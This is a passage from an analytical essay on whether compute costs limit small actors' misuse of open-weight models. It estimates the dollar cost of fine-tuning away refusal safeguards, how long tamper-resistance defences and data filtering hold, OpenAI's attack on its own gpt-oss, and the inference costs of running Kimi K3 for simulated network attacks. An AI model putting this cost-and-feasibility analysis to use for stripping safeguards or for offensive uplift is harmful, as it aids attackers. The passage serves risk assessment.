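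Hosting sites could make altered copies harder to find, but so far they have done little. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged about 17% of the models the paper counted. Stokel-Walker reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Removing the rest would inconvenience casual users more than determined ones, who may already have copies.

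### Does removal spoil the model?

Changing a model's weights to stop it refusing requests could also make it worse at other tasks. If the damage were serious, the low price of removing the safeguards would be misleading, because the actor would end up with a less capable model than the developer released.

The measured damage to the model's abilities is small. Lermen and colleagues found none on their two tests, and Volkov found very little with any of the three methods he tried. But both used exam-style questions, which might not show whether a model had become less reliable on long tasks. Volkov also cautions that his measure of compliance records only whether the model tried to answer. A model that answered every harmful request with gibberish would get a perfect score. He thought the answers looked reasonable to the naked eye, but that is a weak check.

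Better evidence comes from tests OpenAI's own staff ran before the company released gpt-oss, its open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They reported that they only had to adjust the training settings mildly. But they had OpenAI's training systems and expertise, their wider study assumed an attacker with a seven-figure compute budget, and they gave no separate cost for this step. Their result shows that a strong model can lose its refusals and remain capable, but not that an amateur could remove them as cleanly.

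A second doubt is that the largest open-weight models need substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune and run. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, make this argument and therefore expect the risk from these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

Volkov's larger model had about nine times as many weights as his smaller one and took nine times as long to alter. If the time and cost keep rising in proportion to size, altering a model with a trillion weights would take about 11 chip-hours and cost around $36. That is surely too low, because such a model does not fit on one chip and someone has to make many chips work together. But a criminal group could easily pay even a hundred times that amount. At this size, lack of expertise is a more plausible obstacle than lack of money.

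In any case, somebody has got past it. The altered models for sale in the SC Media report include a version of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's leading model. Nobody has published what that alteration cost or how much ability the model lost. A customer doesn't need to know the cost and can find out the loss by trying the model. Open models are also improving quickly, so the next release would probably more than make up for a small loss.

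Tse and colleagues' point holds only for the hardware needed to run the largest models, which is the same for an altered copy as for the original.

### Defences that raise the attacker's bill

Researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards are harder to remove, a property they call tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them slow and expensive.

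The usual measure is the number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands. Each step covers one small batch of examples and takes chip time, so a number of steps is also a sum of money:

$$\text{attacker's bill}=\text{steps}\times\text{chip-hours per step}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

Most defences don't last long. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best ones withstood only several hundred steps in outside testing. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that current methods of this kind can be undone in minutes with a few dozen examples. Defences that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

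O'Brien and colleagues had more success by intervening before training. They reasoned that if a model never learns the dangerous material, removing its safeguards can't expose it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents related to biological threats removed. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless. Their more selective two-stage filter used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

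They measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on the strictest version of the test, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

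They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly defeated the best of the defences added after training.

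Each of these attacks ran for about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the longest attack in the study cost about $68. The table below uses the same rate for weaker defences, with "dozens" taken as 50 and "several hundred" as 500, on the assumption that the cost per step is proportional to model size.

| Steps withstood | 6.9 billion weights | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
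|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.34 | $3.40 | $49 |
| 500 | $3.40 | $34 | $490 |
| 10,000 | $68 | $690 | $9,900 |

These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because a step in one study can involve far more data than a step in another. They are consistent with Casper and colleagues, who expect that even thousands of steps may "cost tens of dollars". Only the figure in the bottom right-hand corner would strain an individual's budget, and a criminal group could afford any of them. Removing a defence from a 70-billion-weight model would cost a group $300,000 only if the defence withstood more than four million steps.

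Tamper resistance is the only part of safeguard removal where the price of compute could matter, because cheaper chips reduce how much protection a given number of steps provides. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the $9,900 attack will cost about $1,350 in five years. Better methods could lower the cost sooner, as they did between 2022 and 2024.

The number of steps an attacker needs may not be stable. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the *Deep Ignorance* study and found that a change requiring little compute, which left a model's behaviour unchanged, could erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage. The paper concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. That seems too strong, since its attacks lasted 293 steps and O'Brien and colleagues' lasted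 10,000. But the result does mean that a developer can't tell from a single test how much compute an attacker would need.

Published copies make open-weight models even harder to defend, because a defence has to deter everyone who might break it and share the result. A cost of $10,000 would put off nearly every individual, but a firm that sells altered models to security researchers can treat it as an ordinary business expense. The defence therefore has to cost more to break than the richest person or company willing to publish can afford, and cheaper chips make little difference to whether such a publisher exists.

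Filtering also protects against fewer kinds of misuse than the biology results might suggest. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering works for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for simpler behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests. It may be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Partial filtering may have no effect. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, yet the model did as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

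A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. One of the defences added after training blocked this, but no combination of defences worked against attackers who both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help, so the attacker may gain little. Nobody seems to have tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but has a search engine is as good an assistant as a model that has that knowledge.

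Where filtering does work, removing the refusals produces a model that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. The actor then has to train that knowledge into the model, which takes suitable data as well as compute. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting that data would be.

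## Training an open-weight model towards a dangerous skill

A model that no longer refuses will attempt any request, but it still makes the same mistakes as before. Capability training is meant to correct those mistakes by improving the model's knowledge or reasoning. This is the harder part of the second premise because it takes more than a few minutes and a few dollars.

### What the extra training needs

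Training on a small set of examples can undo a behaviour such as refusing requests, but teaching a skill such as working out why an experiment failed takes more examples, because the training has to cover the many separate pieces of knowledge the skill depends on.

Developers mostly add skills to a finished model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, which someone first has to write or find. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more common. This method takes fewer worked examples but needs a reliable scorer. A program can check whether a model has solved a puzzle from a hacking competition, but not whether laboratory advice would work, so for that a specialist has to write a marking scheme or someone has to do the experiment.

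Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed occasionally. If it succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from, and 3,000 give a 95% chance. Cheaper compute lets an actor afford more attempts. But if the chance of success is zero, or the scorer can't detect a success, more attempts won't help.

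Someone also has to run the training and notice when it goes wrong, for example when the model learns to score well without doing the task. An actor can therefore have money for chips but lack the data, the scoring method or the people needed for training.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure compute budget, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

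At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars rents 500,000 chip-hours, a little under a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Nearly all malicious small actors would be unable to afford that much compute, let alone V3's final run.

The team took the role of an attacker, using OpenAI's own training systems. They trained one version of gpt-oss for biology, teaching it to use a web browser as it worked, and another for hacking, using competition puzzles. They compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on biology.

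| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
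| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test with long written answers. The released model had scored zero on that test because it refused the questions, and much of the improvement came from the fine-tuned model no longer refusing.

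It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had made extra training material for that weakness. An expert at the 80th percentile, the standard for comparison, answered 54% of the questions correctly. The gap to close was smaller on practical knowledge, where the best open and closed models of the time scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

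The shortfall on protocols may not extend to every kind of laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. Whether a model outperforms experts evidently depends a great deal on the questions and on which experts took the test. All of these tests also measure written answers, and a person who gets good answers can still fail to carry out the lab work.

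The team also tried using more compute on each answer, by having several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and taking the most popular choice. Polling more copies did not raise the score on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Voting corrects scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, polling more copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

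Hacking skill improved even less. The fine-tuned model's gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. One of those methods was to train gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model, which an outside attacker would not have had. Most failures came from the model wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

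Repeated tries did help with the puzzles, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought a well-resourced actor could manage that many when searching published code for flaws on its own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Where the gains came from

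Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals, which costs a few dollars, and from its use of a browser. It could already use a browser when OpenAI released it, though the team trained it to use one better. The released model never refused on the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results there.

This counts against the second premise as worded but supports the argument as a whole. A small actor probably cannot do OpenAI's kind of capability training, so "cheap adaptation" is true mainly of safeguard removal. But on this evidence, an actor who only removes safeguards misses little. OpenAI's attacker had plenty of compute, data and skilled labour, and the model still didn't improve much. Under the minimum rule, the limiting input seems to have been the general ability of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already paid for in pre-training and later training.

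A different attacker could do better. gpt-oss had been through extensive reinforcement learning before the study began, and the team expected only targeted gains from adding more. A less thoroughly trained model might have more room to improve. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small and had gaps, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try further pre-training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

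OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model, though the team brought in SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, for the four outside tests. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so those probably looked less capable than they would be in an attacker's hands. That would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

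For the question of compute, the study's more important limitation is that it assumed a seven-figure budget and didn't compare a $10,000 attacker with a $1 million one. A lot of compute added little beyond what the cheap steps achieved, which is evidence against compute being what limits attackers at the top of that range. But the study can't show how much of the budget those small gains required. If they required $1 million, halving the price of chips would still leave a bill of $500,000, which most criminal groups couldn't afford but a start-up with investors could.

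Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose data and computing power rival a model developer's. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker belongs to the last group. But if anyone in that group publishes the model they trained, everyone in the other groups can use it, just as with altered copies. The publisher may not intend any harm, since Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous skills can be a by-product of training for ordinary science or computer security. If a company trained an open model to find flaws in its customers' software and then published it, attackers could use that skill without paying for the training.

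### Waiting for a better model

When the study came out, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 but already behind the closed models that most worried their developers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent the month before and was treating it as "High" for biology. Anthropic had added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a similar threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added protections during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice make a weapon, though none had definite proof.

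Open models have since far surpassed it at hacking. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. They measured how far a model could get in turning known software flaws into working attacks and in getting through a simulated company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results.

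| Model | Score on exploiting known flaws | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed US models | 76.2% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere. The strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test. In the 41 tasks on software flaws, the leading closed models gained full control of the target in 20, and Kimi K3 in none.

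NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the newest closed ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also says that the model trails the strongest closed models overall. But it isn't weak by the standards of a year earlier. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI tested on its simulated networks scored zero without hints, including the one it had specially trained. Kimi K3 can sometimes complete a 32-step attack, which is well beyond that, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the two sets of networks are different.

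An actor who wanted a better hacking model in August 2025 could have spent up to seven figures on training for a gain of a few points at best, or waited a year and downloaded a much better model. Waiting looks like the better option for small actors, and it requires no training data, scorer or engineers.

Removing a model's safeguards, the cheap half of adaptation, also becomes more valuable as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Wallace and colleagues expected that, at the rate of progress in 2025, even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level. An actor who downloaded one would not need to add any skill to it.

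This holds only while companies go on publishing models with the dangerous skill in them. One has begun to hold some of it back.

### When the developer withholds the data

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

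On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model solved 81.0% of the problems, while a similar version trained without the restrictions solved 90.5%. The restricted model therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot had kept its general coding skills, and a model that programs well can presumably work out much of hacking from those. Nobody has independently verified Moonshot's figures.

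To regain the lost points, an attacker would need a substitute for what Moonshot removed, including the practice environments, and would have to train a model of about 2.8 trillion weights, which would take substantial compute. Few small actors would bother for a gain of less than ten points when the next release might bring as much.

Published results on removing biology data from training seem to conflict. Strict filtering made dangerous material hard for O'Brien and colleagues' models to relearn, but when OpenAI halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, there was no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues checked this by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in that way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not.

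The two results are easier to reconcile if a model meets the same fact in many documents. Suppose a fact appears in *n* documents and the developer removes each document with probability *f*. The chance that at least one copy survives is

$$1-f^{\,n}$$

| Documents containing the fact | A copy survives if the developer removes half | A copy survives if the developer removes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
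| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% |

Halving therefore removes few facts completely, while strict filtering can remove most of those that appear only in specialised sources. The table exaggerates this contrast, because real documents are not independent and a model usually has to be trained on a fact more than once to learn it. The contrast may also explain why filtering would work better for rare technical knowledge than for hacking, since much of the knowledge that matters for hacking appears throughout ordinary programming material.

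The studies also measured different outcomes. OpenAI measured how much biology its model knew, while O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it was to restore missing knowledge. OpenAI had separately filtered out hazardous biosecurity material, and its comparison with o4-mini was designed to test only the halving. The gpt-oss model is also about 17 times the size of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, so it may be better at inferring information missing from its training data.

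Wallace and colleagues take their result as a hint that an attacker would not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. They also say that adding back the documents filtered out of its training data might help. Both could be true if more general biology adds little to a model already trained on a lot of it, while the hazardous documents contain information that was missing from its training data.

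The missing data is easier to collect if someone has already published it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* reports that the filtered models withstood training on up to 25,000 scientific papers. Gathering that many published papers would be tedious, but a patient person with some knowledge of the field could do it. The attack itself cost tens of dollars in chip time, so compute was the attacker's smallest obstacle in that experiment.

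Unpublished practical knowledge is much harder to get. For one of its tests, OpenAI had specialists with PhDs write out laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not online. Producing training data of the same quality would require similar experts. Wallace and colleagues note that even some of the datasets they did assemble took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

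Chan and colleagues expected artificially generated data to spare small groups this work. Most of the cost of generating it is inference, so cheaper compute would help. OpenAI used a stronger model to generate training data, but its fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on protocols. This was only one attempt, and stronger models may produce better data, but an actor who can already use a stronger model without restriction has less need to train a weaker one.

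### Specialised biological models

Some AI models learn from biological data such as protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They predict how molecules behave or propose new ones, mostly for medicine and basic research. The argument that training costs keep dangerous AI from small and malicious actors is weakest for these models, because some, such as AlphaFold, cost roughly $5,000 to train.

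Teaching such a model what its developer filtered out of the training data may also be cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtered models of up to 3 billion weights and measured how much fine-tuning they needed to match unfiltered ones. The larger models started further behind but improved faster with each step, and models of all sizes needed similar amounts of compute to catch up.

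The paper measures that compute in exaFLOPs (10<sup>18</sup> operations). DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 million of them. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for V3, one exaFLOP costs about $1.50, so even 10,000 would cost about $15,000. Smaller models often use chips less efficiently, which would raise the price somewhat. Still, compute at this scale is a minor expense for a criminal group and may be affordable for an individual.

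Filtering therefore looks less durable here than in the language models of O'Brien and colleagues. That may be because training a specialised model takes little compute in total, so restoring the training that filtering removed takes little too. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies used different kinds of model and different measures.

Many users would not need to train anything. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23% of the highest-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and open. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These tools are so easy to obtain that neither compute nor training data can be what keeps most people from having one.

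Expertise is a more likely limit than compute cost. Designs made by AI often fail to work, according to Bengio and colleagues, so researchers have to test them in the real world to find the ones that do. Scoring a design therefore requires a laboratory and people who can run the experiment and interpret it. Cheaper chips would let a user generate more designs, but the user would still need these tests to know which to keep.

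*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly judges that uplift, meaning what an actor can do with a model that they couldn't do by other available means, depends on the user's expertise, access to laboratories and the screening of orders for genetic material, as well as on the model. It treats as unresolved whether an openly released model adds anything to what published sequences and search tools already provide.

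The studies count tools and grade their potential, but nobody has shown how far a person without training gets with one. Developers are adding chat interfaces to specialised tools, and general-purpose AI agents can now operate some of them for the user. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the tools for novices. If an agent could supply the expertise as well as operate the tool, the user would be paying for that expertise through inference, and the price of compute would matter again. Automated laboratories could weaken the remaining physical barrier, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports early signs of that shift.

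## Running a capable model, alone or at scale

Safeguard removal and capability training both leave the actor with model weights that someone still has to run. Someone else may have paid the one-time cost of training, but the actor pays for inference every time it uses the model. The strongest case against the third premise, that something other than compute runs out first, starts from this recurring cost.

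Inference requires chips with enough memory to hold a complete copy of the model, and enough hours on those chips to produce the output the actor wants. Nine-tenths of that memory isn't enough to run the model, even for someone who wants only ten answers. The hours depend on the amount of output, so ten answers take very few, while a gang that wants to hold a million conversations needs a great many.

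### Memory for one copy

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a hard case because it is both capable and enormous. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI stores most of them at about 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the memory it needs is

$$\frac{2.8\times10^{12}\times 4}{8}=1.4\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 1.4 terabytes. AI chips come mounted on cards that each have their own memory. Nvidia's H100, which many companies rent out, has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them.

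The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), written on the day of release. That raises the minimum to about 20 cards, with almost no room for the text the model is working on. The weights must also divide evenly among the cards. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), from the chip-rental company Hyperstack, describes running the model on H100s, where 16 cards were too few and the next number that worked was 32.

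Newer cards have more memory, so fewer are needed. Eight of Nvidia's B300s are just enough to hold the model, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, which is free software for running models. The slightly older B200 has less memory, so at least 16 are needed. Compression lowers the requirement further. QuantTrio says its *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version with most weights cut to 2.5 bits, fits on eight H200 cards, though cutting weights that far usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

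In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model, users put the price of the new H100 cards needed to run it at $550,000 to $660,000. One of them thought a cluster of 16 desktop machines could run it slowly for about $100,000, but had not yet got this working. These are hobbyists' estimates, and the thread includes several corrected mistakes, but they still show that the hardware is too expensive for almost any individual and many criminal groups to buy.

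### What the cards cost to rent

Renting is much cheaper for anyone who needs the model only for a few days. Hyperstack paid $2 per card-hour, or $64 an hour for all 32 cards, a reduced rate for machines the owner can take back at any time. Setup took about 52 minutes and cost $55, mostly for time spent downloading the weights. These figures come from a single run, and Hyperstack has an interest in making the process look easy.

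By October the ordinary price was higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per card-hour for an index of actual transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised rate. At those prices 32 cards cost $88 or $113 an hour, or roughly $64,000 to $82,000 for a month of continuous use. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) found that rates ranged from about $2 to more than $12 between sellers.

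Rental prices have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that cards for immediate rental were sold out. Two later news reports draw on the same price data but give different figures for the H100's rise since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts it at 35%, while the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54% after a fall in the first quarter. Both report that prices for the newer H200 and B200 more than doubled.

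The 49% yearly improvement in operations per dollar, used earlier to estimate how long small actors would wait to train a model, is a long-run average over successive generations of chips, so it is a poor guide to what someone renting a particular chip will pay next month. In 2026 demand outran supply, and hourly rental prices rose above their level at the start of the year. Compute can therefore become more expensive for small actors in some years, even if it gets cheaper over the long run.

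### Paying by the token

Most people who use Kimi K3 send requests to a company that runs the model and charges by the token, instead of renting cards themselves. GMI Cloud, another seller of computing services, lists prices of $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million tokens of input it has recently processed, and $15 per million tokens of output.

Hosting is cheap because customers share the memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, or about 4%, for any one token, but all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory in case the next token needs different ones. A lone user therefore pays for hardware that is mostly idle. For a rented cluster,

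$$\text{cost per token}=\frac{\text{number of cards}\times\text{price per card-hour}}{\text{tokens produced per hour}}$$

and a host raises the bottom of the fraction by serving many people at once. On Hyperstack's cluster one user got 5.8 tokens a second, while four simultaneous requests got 14 between them. The cost per token fell by more than half, though each request ran more slowly.

| Way of running Kimi K3 | Rent per hour | Output tokens per second | Cost of a million output tokens |
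|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | none | varies | $15 |
| 8 GB300 cards, one user | $34 | 111 | about $86 |
| 32 H100 cards, one user | $88 | 5.8 | about $4,200 |

The middle row uses a speed that Hyperstack quotes from vLLM's tests and the lowest price in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, $4.31 per card-hour. A customer might pay twice that, but the newer cards would still produce output at a small fraction of what it costs on the H100s, and another technique that vLLM describes can roughly triple their speed. The H100 cluster was also deliberately simple and linked by an ordinary network, so a skilled team could improve on it.

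These differences are much larger than any plausible change in chip prices. Halving the rent on the H100s would lower the cost of a million tokens from $4,200 to $2,100, but a hosted service already charges only $15 for the same number. An actor short of compute therefore gains far more by changing how it gets the model than by waiting for cheaper chips.

A lone individual with $3,000 could rent 32 H100s for 34 hours, enough to produce about 700,000 tokens. The same money would produce about 35 million tokens on the newer cards, or 200 million through a hosted service if input were free. By the definition used here, compute is not the binding barrier if this person can use a hosted service, but it is if they insist on a private copy and can get only the older cards, because more compute would then let them do more with the model.

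Someone might want a private copy of a model because a host can refuse service. But the host might not do so, and NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with AISI and CAISI's test of the hosted model. A customer with the same access would not have needed to alter the model or rent a cluster. Moonshot could still have closed a suspicious account, but the test doesn't show how quickly it would have noticed one.

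Publishing the weights also lets other companies host the model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but exempts internal use. Such a licence may restrain reputable companies, but it gives Moonshot no technical means of stopping a host that ignores it, so an actor turned away by one service can look for another.

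### A smaller model on a home computer

The other way around the memory requirement is to use a smaller model. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text. A person who already owns such a card pays only for electricity. GPUTable's cheapest listings for renting one were $0.06 to $0.14 an hour, so running it all year would cost about $500 to $1,200. Some of the site's lowest prices look implausibly low, but a small criminal group could still afford ten times as much.

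How much ability the actor gives up by running a model at home depends on the task. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B would fit on a gaming graphics card, and Stanford HAI found it comparable to Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, on several benchmarks.

The gap is probably large for long attacks on computer networks, but it has to be inferred for a model of OLMo's size because the available comparisons are between big open-weight models and closed ones. Even gpt-oss, with nearly four times as many weights as OLMo, scored zero without hints on OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025. AISI also found that short tasks can overstate a model's ability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on separate short hacking tasks, but in the 32-step simulated attack it fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model that had come out seven months earlier. Small models that do well on exam questions could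 also fall behind on long attacks.

The loss may hardly matter for fraud. A message to a potential victim needs to be fluent and plausible, and small models have been able to write such messages for some time. Writing one doesn't require 32 connected steps or a model with a trillion weights.

### What 100 million tokens bought

AISI and CAISI's evaluation gives the best evidence of what a large inference budget achieves. Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at the simulated attack, and it reached step 17 of 32 on average.

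Reaching step 17 takes less than half the work of the full attack. According to TechInformed, the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge. The test also placed the model inside the network, whereas a real attacker would have to gain access first. Nobody was defending the network, so the model faced no consequences for actions that would have set off an alarm. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone directs it and gets it inside.

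A run that uses the full 100 million tokens is inexpensive. AISI estimated that one cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Even the most expensive cost less than a dollar per million tokens, presumably because a model working through a long task keeps re-reading its own record, and those tokens are heavily discounted. If Kimi K3 wrote 1% of the tokens, took in another 2% as new input and re-read the rest, its run would cost about $50 at the hosted price. The cost could range from $30 if it re-read everything to $1,500 if it wrote everything.

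So a lone individual can afford as much inference as AISI and CAISI allowed each model. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It had plenty of its token budget left, but using it got the average run no further.

AISI can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. More tokens from the same model didn't solve the problem, but Kimi K3, a better model that came out about a month after GLM-5.2, got six steps further on the same token limit.

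Results on the shorter tasks support the same conclusion. AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and later raised the limit to 50 million on a fuller set of tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models. The twentyfold increase may well have raised every model's scores, but the open-weight models did not catch up with newer closed ones.

The exploit benchmark separates partial progress from success even more sharply. It gives credit for 16 stages of turning a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without once gaining full control of its target. A partial exploit is of little use to a criminal. The Decoder suggests that the model may have fallen short because of how it was trained. If Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's models, as an American official has alleged, those answers would have contained little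 advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. That is conjecture, but if it is right, a larger inference budget would not necessarily close the gap.

Extra reasoning can also be wasted on easy problems. When Hyperstack asked Kimi K3 how three friends should split a bill, the high-effort setting used 3.4 times as many reasoning tokens as the low-effort setting and gave the same correct answer. This single example is weak evidence. Additional compute helps most with tasks that a model often fails but sometimes completes.

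### When another attempt is worth buying

Kimi K3's one success in ten puts the simulated attack in that range. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success and would cost $1,100 at $50 each. A model that succeeds 65% of the time, roughly the rate of the best closed models, needs only three runs to reach a 90% chance. More compute can therefore make up for much of a model's lower ability, provided its chance of success isn't zero.

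The 10% estimate is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The average cost of a completed attack is the price of a run divided by the success rate, so it is $500 at 10% but could be as low as $110 or as high as $20,000.

Real networks add a complication that the simulation left out, which is that failed attempts may alert someone. Suppose each run succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed run has a probability *d* of being noticed, after which the defender shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through with probability

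$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

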